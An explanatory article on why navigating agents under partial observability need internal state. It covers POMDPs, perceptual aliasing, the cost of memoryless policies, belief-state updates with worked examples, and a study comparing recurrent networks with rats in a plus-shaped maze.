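# Spatial memory in navigating agents: why partial observability calls for internal state

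## What a navigating agent can and cannot observe

Spatial memory is the information a moving agent keeps about where it is, where it has been and where things are. The agent may be an animal, a robot, or a program steering a simulated body through a maze. Nearly all such agents work under partial observability, meaning that what they sense now does not determine the full state of their environment. They may therefore need to keep information from earlier moments to choose well now. Roboticists, neuroscientists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and reward) have all studied what information an agent needs to keep and when it needs to keep any.

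### A robot in an office building

Suppose a wheeled robot has to find the printer in an unfamiliar office building. Its single forward-facing camera shows a grey corridor with two doors. From this image alone, the robot cannot tell which floor it is on, how far along the corridor it is, or which compass direction it is facing (its heading). Walls block its view into the rooms. It also cannot tell whether it passed these doors a minute ago. Unless the printer is in this corridor, the robot cannot tell where it is either.

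A robot with a map of the corridors can still lose its place. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with an example in which the robot sometimes stays where it is when it tries to move, overshoots a turn, or mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. It might end up almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. The corners look alike from inside, which is an example of perceptual aliasing, where two different places or situations produce the same observation.

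### States, actions and rewards

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. The boundary between them usually lies inside a robot's body, with the motors and sensors counted as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will.

At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, which is a single number. In *NavHarness* (2026), a navigation system for robots that keep notes on the houses they work in, the agent can move forward 0.25 m, turn 15° left or right, or stop. Travelling down a ten-metre corridor therefore takes forty actions, and turning around takes twelve.

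The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the designer has to choose rewards that favour the wanted behaviour. For a maze, a common choice is −1 for every step before the exit, which makes the quickest escape the best one. Many designers also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ^(*k*−1), where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, ten points for finding the printer count in full if they arrive on the next step and as about 3.7 a hundred steps later.

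A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each action in each situation. An episode is one run of the task, such as one trip through a maze. When the next episode starts, the environment returns to a starting situation and the agent loses its memory of the previous episode.

The state is the situation of the environment at one moment, including everything that affects what happens next. Suppose a door opens only for a robot that has picked up a key card. If two robots stand on the same spot facing the door and only one has the card, the door will open for that one alone, so position and heading are not a full state. Once the state also records who has the card, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, and knowing the past doesn't improve the prediction. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and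 Barto advise reading as a requirement on the state, not on the decision process.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a task with that property using states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and rewards. The agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state, so it doesn't need memory. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Howard's result that, for tasks that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state.

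### The partially observable model

In an MDP, the robot in the corridor would observe the state, but it actually receives an image. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this difference between observation and state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) credit the formalism to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström and his paper *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Operations researchers developed it further, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra then connected their work to artificial intelligence, using the lost robot as their opening example.

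*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) defines a POMDP as a tuple, or ordered list, of six parts: ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R⟩. In the office building, these parts are as follows.

- S is the set of states. One state gives a floor, a position, a heading and whatever else can vary, such as which doors stand open and where the printer is.
- A is the set of actions: forward, left, right, stop.
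- Ω is the set of observations, here every image that the camera could deliver.
- T holds the transition probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Forward" might take the robot to the next square with probability 0.8, leave it where it is with probability 0.1 and carry it one square too far with probability 0.1.
- O holds the observation probabilities. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. At a T-junction, a poor camera might report a T-junction eight times in ten and an L-junction the other two.
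- R gives the rewards, for instance −1 for each step until the robot reaches the printer.

Some authors add the discount rate as a seventh part. Only Ω and O are new compared with the MDP, and together they cover two problems, noise and aliasing. If a noisy sensor is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the robot can stand still, look again and become steadily more certain. Aliasing occurs when two states always give the same observation. The fourth-floor and seventh-floor corners may be aliased, in which case the robot cannot tell them apart by looking again from the same spot. It has to go and read a sign, or remember which button it pressed in the lift.

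How much of the state is hidden from an agent depends on its sensors as well as on the place. The benchmark *360CityArena* (2026) puts agents into virtual city streets, with or without a map that marks their position and heading. Without the map, an agent has to infer both, even though the streets are the same.

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. Spaan shows that such a policy is not generally enough for optimal behaviour in POMDPs, so the agent needs some form of memory. In principle, the agent could store every past observation and action, but this record would keep growing. The classical alternative is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done.

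### Weights and internal state

Many navigating agents are neural networks, which turn an image into a choice of action through long sequences of arithmetic operations. One of the two places a network can hold information is its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts over many episodes and that normally stay fixed during each one. If every training episode took place in the same building, the weights can encode that the stairs are next to the kitchen. They cannot record that the robot passed the kitchen twenty seconds ago, because they don't change during the episode.

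That second sort of fact has to go into internal state, the information that an agent carries from one moment to the next and updates as it acts. A plain feedforward network has none. An image goes in, an action comes out, and the next image meets exactly the same network, so its policy is memoryless. A recurrent network feeds its own hidden activity back into itself. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on robot control, has the standard equations:

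h_k = ρ_θ(o_k, h_{k−1})  and  y_k = g_θ(h_k)

Here o_k is the observation at step k, h_k is the hidden activity, y_k is the output, and θ denotes the weights. The network uses the same θ at every step but updates h each time. Suppose one number in h changes from 0 to 1 when the robot passes a red door, then stays at 1. Ten corridors later, the network can still act on that information, even though no image since then has shown the door.

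Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, add the agent's own action as an input to the state update. This is useful for navigation because a robot that turns from one stretch of wall to an identical one sees the same thing before and after, and the command to turn may be its only evidence that it now faces the other way.

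A recurrent network's hidden activity has a fixed size, so the network must compress its past and can lose information. Other designs store recent inputs unchanged. Some early game-playing agents received the last four frames together, and a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a fixed window of past inputs. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) call the length of that window K and treat any dependence reaching further back as a different and harder kind of memory problem. With K = 100 and steps of 0.25 m, the window covers at most 25 m of walking. A robot can also write notes or draw a plan in ordinary computer storage, and these count as internal state because the robot carries them and updates them as it goes.

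The division between fixed weights and changing internal state has exceptions. In *Backpropamine* (2020), the connections between recurrent units are plastic, so some of the weights change during an episode. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses ordinary weights but carries the network's hidden activity from one episode to the next as long as the environment stays the same. The network slowly learns, through changes to its weights, how to learn a new environment, and its hidden activity stores facts about the current one.

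Cherepanov and colleagues criticize researchers for using "memory" to mean several different things. They separate knowledge of one environment within one episode from skills that carry over between environments or episodes. The first, narrower sense is the useful one for navigation. In that sense, an agent's memory is its internal state, while its weights hold what it learned in training.

### Pose and frames of reference

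An agent's pose is its position and heading. On a flat floor, it can be written as (x, y, θ), two coordinates and an angle (this θ is unrelated to the weights above). Spaan observes that many robots cannot identify their own pose unambiguously from their on-board sensors. An agent can estimate its pose by path integration, adding up its own movements from a known start.

Pose links two ways of describing where things are. An egocentric description is relative to the agent's own body, such as a door being three metres ahead and one to the left. An allocentric description is relative to the surrounding world, such as the same door being at the point (13, 5), in metres east and north of the main entrance. Camera images are egocentric, and a floor plan is allocentric.

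An agent needs its pose (its position and heading) to convert what it sees into map positions. For example, suppose a robot at (10, 4) sees a door three metres ahead and one metre to its left. If the robot faces east, the door is at (13, 5). If it faces north, the door is at (9, 7). An error in heading therefore misplaces everything the robot sees, and more distant objects are misplaced by more.

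### Goals that stay put and goals that move

In a fixed-goal task, the goal is in the same place in every episode, so the agent can learn its location during training. In a within-episode search task, the goal moves between episodes, and sometimes the layout changes too, so the agent has to find the goal and remember its location during the episode.

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu et al., 2016) used 3D mazes with either static or random goals. The agent began at a random place, and each time it reached the goal, the simulator moved it to a new starting point from which it had to find its way back to the goal. The goal never moved in the static mazes, while in the random-goal mazes it moved between episodes but stayed in place within each one, for up to 10,800 steps in the larger maze. In a random-goal maze, an agent should first explore, then remember what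 it found and return by a short route.

A POMDP makes the difference precise. A floor with 1,000 squares and 24 possible headings allows 24,000 poses. If the printer never moves, its location is a constant of the task, and those 24,000 states are enough. If the printer can be on any square, its location becomes part of the state, so there are 24 million states, and the agent doesn't know at the start where the printer is. Its weights can still store a good search strategy, and the layout if that stays the same, but not the printer's location in the current episode. How trained agents behave in each case has to be determined by experiment.

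Search tasks also vary in how much of the environment is new to the agent. In *Backpropamine*, the maze walls stay fixed and only an invisible reward square moves between episodes. In the task that Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues describe in *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), the agent starts at a random pose in a building it has never explored and must find an object such as a chair. Other tests fall between these two by allowing some preparation. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) distinguishes agents with no prior exposure to a building, agents given a recorded walk through it, and agents allowed to travel up to a set distance to explore it, and recommends that researchers always report which applies.

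### Representations and maps

A representation is information inside an agent that varies with some fact about the world, in a form the agent can use in later choices. Even a single number counts, if it is 1 when the printer is upstairs and 0 when it is not.

A map is a representation of a layout from which the agent can work out routes, including routes it has not taken. An agent can have plenty of memory without having a map. In one test that Bhethanabhotla and colleagues use, a cue at the start of a corridor of length 75 shows which way to turn at the far end, then disappears. The agent has to remember only a single bit, left or right, and needs no other knowledge of the layout. A robot that remembers its list of turns from the entrance to the printer has more information and can repeat the trip. But if someone closes a fire door on the way, the robot needs more than this list to find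 another route, such as a map that includes the other staircase.

As the robot in *NavHarness* moves, its software fills in a grid map of each floor, marking every cell as free, occupied or unexplored. The navigation program queries the grid to preview routes. Updating the grid depends on the robot's pose, so when the robot loses track of where it is, the software stops updating the grid until tracking returns.

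It can be hard to tell whether a neural network uses a map. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a walker follows the right-hand wall through a maze while a network receives the 7×7 patch of cells around the walker at each step. The patches do not directly show the walker's position. After the walk, the network has to give the shortest path from start to goal. Repeating the walker's moves would give the wrong answer if the walker had entered a dead end, so the network needs more than recall. In a maze without loops, however, it could find the shortest path without a map by removing the dead ends from a remembered list of moves.

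## The cost of acting on the current view alone

A robot leaving a lift into a blank corridor can act on its current view alone if the right move is the same on every floor. But if the printer is to the left on the fourth floor and to the right on the seventh, and the corridors look alike, the robot can't work out from its camera image which way to go, however good the camera is. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the name perceptual aliasing for this problem. The paper's block-stacking agent could attend to only two objects at a time, so two different piles gave it the same 20-bit input whenever it attended to similar parts of them.

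Aliasing hurts a memoryless policy when situations that look alike call for different actions, because the policy has to respond to all of them in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but its view is the same either way.

### A corridor of three identical cells

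In a small example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, we can calculate exactly how much worse an agent does without memory. The agent starts in the leftmost of three cells in a row, and the goal lies just beyond the third. At each step it chooses left or right and receives a reward of −1. In cells 1 and 3 the actions work as named, except that a wall keeps the agent in place if it goes left in cell 1. In cell 2 the actions are reversed, so "right" takes the agent back to cell 1 and "left" takes it to cell 3. All three cells look the same to the agent.

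There are only two deterministic memoryless policies, and both fail. An agent that always goes left stays in cell 1 forever. An agent that always goes right moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

A memoryless agent can do better by choosing at random. Suppose it goes right with probability *p*, and let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the average number of steps it needs to reach the goal from each cell. Each of these is one step plus whatever remains after that step:

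N₁ = 1 + pN₂ + (1 − p)N₁

N₂ = 1 + pN₁ + (1 − p)N₃

N₃ = 1 + (1 − p)N₂

The first equation simplifies to N₁ = N₂ + 1/p. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives N₂ = (3 − p) + (1 − p(1 − p))N₂, so N₂ = (3 − p)/(p(1 − p)). Adding 1/p gives the average from the start:

N₁ = (4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p))

The average number of steps grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1, the two deterministic policies. Setting the derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The minimum average is then 6 + 4√2, or about 11.7 steps.

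| Rule | Average steps from cell 1 |
|---|---|
| Always right, or always left | Never arrives |
| Right 5% of the time | 82.1 |
| Right 95% of the time | 44.2 |
| Right 50% of the time | 12 |
| Right 59% of the time (best memoryless policy) | 11.7 |
| Right, left, right | 3 |

The last rule in the table requires memory, since the agent has to know how many steps it has taken. But the agent needs to remember only its last move if it starts with right and then alternates between left and right. That single bit of internal state cuts the trip from 11.7 steps to 3. The best random policy finishes in three steps only about one time in seven, because it has to choose right, left and right by luck.

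Remembering the last few images would not help an agent that had been in the corridor for some time, because the images are all the same. The useful information is in the agent's own actions, so it matters that a recurrent network can receive its previous action as an input.

### How large the loss can be

A memoryless agent takes about nine extra steps in the corridor. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that the loss from acting without memory has no upper limit. Its example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The actions swap roles between the two states, much as left and right do in the middle of the corridor.

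With R = 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that can see the state earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that always takes the same action earns 1 at most once, then gets stuck and loses 1 at every later step, so its total is −8 at best. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step averages 0. These gaps grow in proportion to R, so a random memoryless policy can beat the best deterministic one by any margin, and an agent that sees the state can beat the best random policy by any margin.

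An agent that alternates between A and B does nearly as well as one that sees the state. At worst it loses 1 on the first step and earns 1 on every step after that, for a total of 8. Singh and colleagues don't count this policy as memoryless because the agent has to keep track of time.

The same thing happens in mazes. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which the agent senses only the walls immediately around it. Cells 3 and 9 look the same, and an agent that always makes the same move in both goes round in a loop and never reaches the reward in cell 13. The best memoryless agent chooses randomly between east and west whenever it sees that pattern of walls. Montúfar and colleagues also proved that the amount of randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs depends on the amount of aliasing, whatever the rewards,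 so an agent in a building with few look-alike places needs little randomness.

But random choice is often a poor substitute for memory. In another of their examples, the agent faces *n* situations that all look alike. One action out of *n* resolves each situation, and the others change nothing. The best memoryless policy chooses every action with equal probability. This is like trying ten keys in a lock and putting each one back on the ring after it fails, which takes ten attempts on average. Setting the failed keys aside reduces the average to five and a half.

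Choosing at random can also be dangerous. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a memoryless agent sometimes has to take an action it would not choose if it knew the situation, because the alternatives risk disaster. If a robot cannot tell a ramp from a flight of stairs, it may have to take a long detour around both.

In an MDP, one policy can be optimal from every state at once, but aliased places can require different actions from a policy that treats them the same. In the three-cell corridor, always going right is ideal for an agent that starts in cell 3, which reaches the goal in one step, but an agent that starts in cell 1 and follows the same rule never reaches it. Singh and colleagues constructed a task with a similar conflict, in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. The best memoryless policy therefore depends on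 how often the agent is in each place.

The best memoryless policy is hard to find. *Learning What to Memorize* (Demir, 2021) credits Littman (1994) with classifying the search as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the tasks get larger. With 30 possible observations and four actions, there are 4³⁰ deterministic memoryless policies, or about a billion billion. In an MDP, an algorithm can avoid checking them all by improving the choice in one state at a time. Kaelbling (1996) explains that this fails under aliasing, where different places look alike, because changing the policy also changes how often the agent is in each of those places, and therefore what its actions appear to do. Improving one choice can then make another worse. Even the best memoryless policy may perform very badly. In Kaelbling's example of an agent looking for a printer,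 every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average.

Memory solves these problems by making places distinguishable. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, treats an agent's memory as part of the environment, so reading it counts as sensing and writing to it counts as acting. If the agent in the three-cell corridor has a step counter, it observes "grey cell, 0", then "grey cell, 1", then "grey cell, 2", and a fixed rule that uses only the current observation takes it to the goal in three steps.

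It is hard to decide what an agent should remember. It could add its recent observations and actions to the current observation, but Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, note that this doesn't scale when the agent needs information from long ago to tell two places apart. With 30 possible observations and four actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by 120.

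### When aliasing is harmless

An agent does not need to tell all places apart. If all the places that produce a given observation call for the same action, a memoryless policy loses nothing by treating them alike. A robot partway along a corridor should usually keep going, whether it is ten or twelve metres from the end. Fox notes that many real tasks have optimal or near-optimal memoryless policies. Wall following is a familiar example of a simple rule that can work well.

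Whitehead and Ballard call aliasing a potential "blessing" because an agent that ignores irrelevant differences has far fewer cases to learn about. A complete description of how 20 blocks are arranged on a table has to distinguish more than forty billion states, but almost none of those differences affect the next move.

They also found that aliasing can ruin learning even when it does no harm to the policy being learned. Their example is a line of seven states, numbered 0 to 6, with a reward of 5,000 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. States 2 and 5 look the same, but the agent should go right in every state, so "always go right" is a perfect memoryless policy.

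The agent in this example uses one-step Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a discount rate of 0.8, the true value of state 2 is 2,048 and that of state 5 is 4,000, but the agent has only one estimate for both. If it always goes right, it passes through each of them once per trial, and the shared estimate settles at about 2,690, while the estimate for state 4 is only about 2,150.

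From state 3, the agent can go right to state 4, which it estimates at 2,150, or left to state 2, which it estimates at 2,690 because it cannot distinguish state 2 from state 5. So it learns to turn back, which is a mistake because going left from state 3 always leads to state 2. Once the agent keeps turning back, it rarely reaches state 5, the shared estimate falls, and going right looks better again. The policy never settles. For this kind of learning to be safe, Whitehead and Ballard require the aliased states to share both their best action and its value.

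Their own remedy was to have the agent shift its attention four times before each move, then normally act on the view with the highest estimated reward. Whenever an estimate proved too high, the algorithm cut it to zero, so the agent gradually came to rely on views that identified the situation. The method assumes that such a view exists and that the world is deterministic. It would work for the robot with a charger behind it, which only has to turn around, but not for an agent in the three-cell corridor, where there is nothing else to see.

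### A maze with a cue at the start

In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks with and without internal state on the same maze tasks and compared them with rats. Neuroscientists associate the hippocampus, a part of the brain, with memories of events and maps of the surroundings. Neurons in one of its regions, CA3, have many connections to each other, so the region resembles a recurrent network.

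The data on rats came from earlier experiments in a plus-shaped maze. On each trial, the experimenters blocked one arm to leave a T. A rat started at the north or the south end, walked to the junction and chose one of two side arms, only one of which held a reward. Under the egocentric rule, the reward was always on the same side of the rat's body. Under the allocentric rule, it was always in the same arm, so the correct turn depended on which end the rat started from. The rats had to learn by trial and error which rule applied, and they came to do better than chance under both.

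Pedamonti and colleagues rebuilt the maze as a 9×9 grid. Their agent could move forward or rotate left or right. Two objects marked the north starting point and two different ones marked the south. In the basic version, the agent saw only a 3×3 patch of cells and could not see behind itself, so it lost sight of the markers as it walked away from them. By the time it reached the junction, a trial from the north looked the same as one from the south.

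In the egocentric task this aliasing did no harm, because the reward was always to the right. In the allocentric task, the agent had to turn left when it came from the north and right when it came from the south. The reward never moved, so a network could store the reward's location in its weights. But the starting end varied between trials, so the agent needed one bit of internal state to remember it, as in the long corridor with a cue that Bhethanabhotla and colleagues use.

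The two main networks had the same layers, with 50 units standing in for CA3 that were recurrent in one network and feedforward in the other. Each network trained for 10,000 trials in blocks of 25, with the starting point alternating between blocks. The recurrent network learned all four subtasks (two rules, two starting points). The feedforward network learned the egocentric task perfectly but stayed around chance on the allocentric one.

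The feedforward network had learned to turn right every time, which is correct in three of the four subtasks and wrong only for allocentric trials from the north. It therefore scored 100 per cent on the egocentric task, 50 per cent on the allocentric one and 75 per cent overall. The overall score could easily look like partial mastery of the maze, even though the network ignored the markers. Its performance did not change when the researchers removed the markers at random after training.

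To check whether the feedforward network had learned both rules and then forgotten one, Pedamonti and colleagues added two standard methods for protecting old knowledge during new learning. Neither helped. Recurrent connections alone were not enough either, because a network whose recurrent weights stayed fixed during training also failed to learn all the tasks.

The researchers then widened the view from 3×3 cells to 5×5, 7×7 and finally the whole maze. The feedforward network solved both tasks only with the whole maze in view, and it then did as well as the recurrent network. It could still see the markers at the junction, so it did not need to remember them. Widening the view to 7×7 did not help, which makes sense because the agent could not see behind itself.

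Trained with the markers always visible, the recurrent network came to depend on seeing them. When the researchers removed the markers after the decision point, both networks failed completely. A network that can remember may not learn to do so if its training never requires it.

The recurrent network that had trained with the narrow view coped much better with changes:

- It had trained with a corridor four steps long and could still manage one of 32 steps. The feedforward network also coped with longer corridors in the egocentric task, where it needed no memory.
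- It still worked with half the markers missing. With few or no markers left, it fell back on turning right.
- When the researchers placed a distracting object next to the markers, it still succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, while the feedforward network dropped to chance.
- When the markers appeared only some of the time during training, it learned to spend longer near the start, apparently to gather more evidence before setting off. Rats also take longer to respond when the evidence is ambiguous.

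Rats and the recurrent network also had similar difficulties. In an earlier experiment, removing the visual cues harmed the rats' performance under the allocentric rule but not under the egocentric one.

Pedamonti and colleagues also compared activity inside the networks with recordings from 612 neurons in CA1, the hippocampal region that receives CA3's output. They split the activity into parts related to the current rule, to time and to whether the choice was correct. The two rules were clearly separated in both the rats and the recurrent network, and the rule accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the rats and 27 per cent in the recurrent network. The feedforward network mixed the rules together. Both networks matched the rats equally well on the part related to whether the choice was correct.

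The behavioural evidence is less clear. The recurrent network matched the rats better than the feedforward one did in how long it spent at each point along the route, but a recurrent network trained with the whole maze in view matched them slightly better still, so the comparison does not favour partial observability on this measure.

The simulated task also differed from the real one. The networks had a separate set of outputs for each rule, and the researchers switched between them, so the networks, unlike the rats, never had to work out which rule applied. The simulation was designed so that the networks lost sight of the markers, while the rats walked between walls only 5 cm high, with cues on the walls of the surrounding room. Pedamonti and colleagues infer from the rats' speed and head direction that the rats did not have all the information all the time, but a rat that was unsure at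 the junction may have been able to look up and see the cues.

The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about networks than about brains. It shows that a feedforward network with a limited view cannot solve the allocentric task and that a recurrent one can, but it does not show that rats use CA3 to do so. The researchers point out that other loops in the hippocampus, such as the one between CA1 and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, could do the same job. They propose testing their account directly by disrupting the recurrent connections in animals. If the account is right, the animals should become worse at handling new versions of the maze and cues that come and go.

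## Belief states: combining past observations into an estimate of the present

The recurrent network in the plus-shaped maze only had to remember which end it had started from. A robot in a real building usually has to combine many pieces of weaker evidence, and a belief state does this by giving a probability to each possible hidden state.

Kaelbling and colleagues split an agent that uses a belief state into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief after every action and observation, and a policy chooses the next action from the belief alone.

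### The update

The estimator needs a model of the environment, which consists of the POMDP's transition probabilities T and observation probabilities O. When the agent takes action *a* and then observes *o*, the estimator turns the old belief b into a new belief b′ in three steps.

1. Predict with the action. For each state s′, add up the probability of arriving there from every state the agent might have been in.
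2. Weight by the observation. Multiply each result by the probability of observing *o* in that state.
3. Normalize. Divide every result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1 again.

In one line:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator, the total from the second step, is the probability that the agent would observe *o*. The formula is Bayes' rule, and the procedure is often called a Bayes filter.

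### Five cells in a loop

Suppose a robot is in a ring-shaped corridor of five cells, where moving forward from cell 5 leads back to cell 1. There are doors at cells 1, 2 and 4. The robot's sensor reports a door with probability 0.9 beside a door and 0.1 beside a blank wall. The robot has a map of the ring but no idea where it is, so its initial belief gives each cell a probability of 0.2.

The sensor reports a door. The robot has not moved, so there is nothing to predict. Weighting gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for each cell with a door and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for each of the others. The total across the five cells is 0.58, and dividing by it gives 31 per cent for cells 1, 2 and 4 and about 3 per cent for cells 3 and 5.

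Then the robot moves forward one cell. If the move always succeeds, the prediction step shifts every probability one cell along, so cell 2 receives the 31 per cent from cell 1. The sensor reports a door again. Cell 2 now gets 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.279. Each of the other four cells gets about 0.031, because it was either likely but has no door, or unlikely but has one. After normalizing, the belief in cell 2 is 69 per cent.

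| Belief (per cent) | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 (door) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (door) | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After the first door reading | 31.0 | 31.0 | 3.4 | 31.0 | 3.4 |
| After moving forward | 3.4 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 3.4 | 31.0 |
| After the second door reading | 7.7 | 69.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Each reading on its own fits three cells equally well. Together they favour cell 2 because it is the only cell that has a door and directly follows another cell with a door. If the robot moves forward once more and the sensor reports no door, its belief that it is in cell 3 reaches 87 per cent.

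When movement is unreliable, the prediction step blurs the belief as well as shifting it. If the robot fails to move one time in ten, the second door reading raises its belief that it is in cell 2 to only 62 per cent.

An agent can also learn from not seeing something. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of four cells in a row, with a goal in the third and the other three looking the same. Each move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. The agent starts equally likely to be in any of the three identical cells, then moves east twice without seeing the goal. The probability it assigns to being in the fourth cell, just past the goal, rises from 33 to 45 per cent after the first move and to 74 per cent after the second.

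### Why the rest of the history adds nothing

A belief state is a sufficient statistic for the agent's past, so an agent that has it cannot choose better by also consulting its old observations and actions. This follows from the Markov property. The past affects what happens next only through the current state, and the belief already gives the probability of each possible current state. The probability of any future event is therefore the average of its probability from each state, weighted by the belief in that state. The rest of the history isn't needed for this calculation or for the next belief update, which uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation.

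For example, a second robot in the ring might see a door, back up one cell, see a door there too, and then roll forward with its sensor off. It would end with the same belief as the first robot, 69 per cent in cell 2 and 7.7 per cent in each of the other cells. The two robots have different histories, but the same plan is best for both.

The guarantee depends on the model being correct. If the door sensor is actually right only 60 per cent of the time, two door readings justify a belief of 27 per cent that the robot is in cell 2, and a robot that overestimates the sensor's accuracy will act too boldly.

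The agent also needs to keep the whole distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues considered using only the most probable state and rejected it as a general solution, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. Suppose the robot in the ring can press a button that earns 10 points in cell 2 and loses 10 anywhere else. Pressing it would lose 3.8 points on average after one door reading and gain 3.8 after two. A robot that kept only its best guess might settle on cell 2 after the first reading, since that cell ties for most probable, and press too early. With the full belief, the robot can work out that it should take another reading first.

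### The cost of planning with beliefs

If an agent treats its belief as the state, its problem becomes an ordinary MDP, because it always knows its own belief. But there are infinitely many beliefs, since probabilities vary continuously. Even in the five-cell ring, specifying a belief takes four numbers, with the fifth determined because all five sum to 1. In the office with 24,000 poses, it takes 23,999 numbers, or almost 24 million if the printer can be anywhere.

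To plan exactly, an agent has to compare conditional plans, which Kaelbling and colleagues call policy trees. Each tree specifies a first action, then a next action for every possible observation, and so on. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees of two steps, 128 of three steps and more than two billion of five. The value of a tree is a linear function of the belief, so the best achievable value at any belief is the highest value these functions take there. A planner can therefore discard every tree that is not the best at any belief. In practice this usually removes most of them, but the worst cases are still intractable.

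According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Approximate planners give up exactness for speed. QMDP assumes that the agent will know the true state after its next action, so the agent has no reason to use a step to read a sign. It expects to find out where it is anyway. POMCP samples possible futures and searches among them. Both need a model of the environment, or at least a simulator.

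Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, list three reasons to doubt that animals compute full beliefs. An animal would have to know the probabilities that govern its environment, the belief grows with the number of states, and it covers every state, including those that don't matter for the task. Robots face the same difficulties, which are the main reason to look for a less demanding alternative.

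### Windows and predictions

The simplest substitute for a belief is a window of recent observations and actions. In the five-cell ring, suppose the sensor is perfect and the robot moves forward at every step. Its last two readings identify its position only when it is in cell 2. Three readings cannot distinguish cell 1 from cell 4, because the readings ending at either cell are door, wall, door. Four readings always identify the cell. If the sensor made errors, older readings would still be useful, but a window discards them. A belief incorporates every reading and never needs more than five numbers.

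Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a different substitute in 2001, the predictive state representation. Its basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as "move forward, see a door". The prediction for a test is the probability that the agent would make those observations if it took those actions. The agent stores its predictions for a small set of tests whose predictions determine those for every other test, instead of estimating which hidden state it is in.

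In the ring, five predictions are enough: the chances that the sensor will report a door after one, two, three, four and five moves forward. Strictly, each is a sum over several tests that differ in the readings along the way. For the robot that has seen two doors, the chances are 28, 78, 28, 78 and 78 per cent. One can calculate the belief in every cell from these five numbers, and the five numbers from the beliefs. Unlike the beliefs, the predictions refer only to things the robot can do and observe, so it can check them by trying. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that an agent never needs more tests than the POMDP has hidden states.

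A probability for each state is therefore only one form of sufficient statistic. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" in this wider sense, for any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

### Recurrent networks as approximate belief trackers

A recurrent network can learn its own summary. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the two kinds of update have the same form:

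b_t = f(b_{t−1}; a_{t−1}, o_t)  and  h_t = u(h_{t−1}; a_{t−1}, o_t)

The function f is the Bayes filter, which requires T and O, while u is learned in training. A network could therefore learn to compute something close to a belief without being given T or O.

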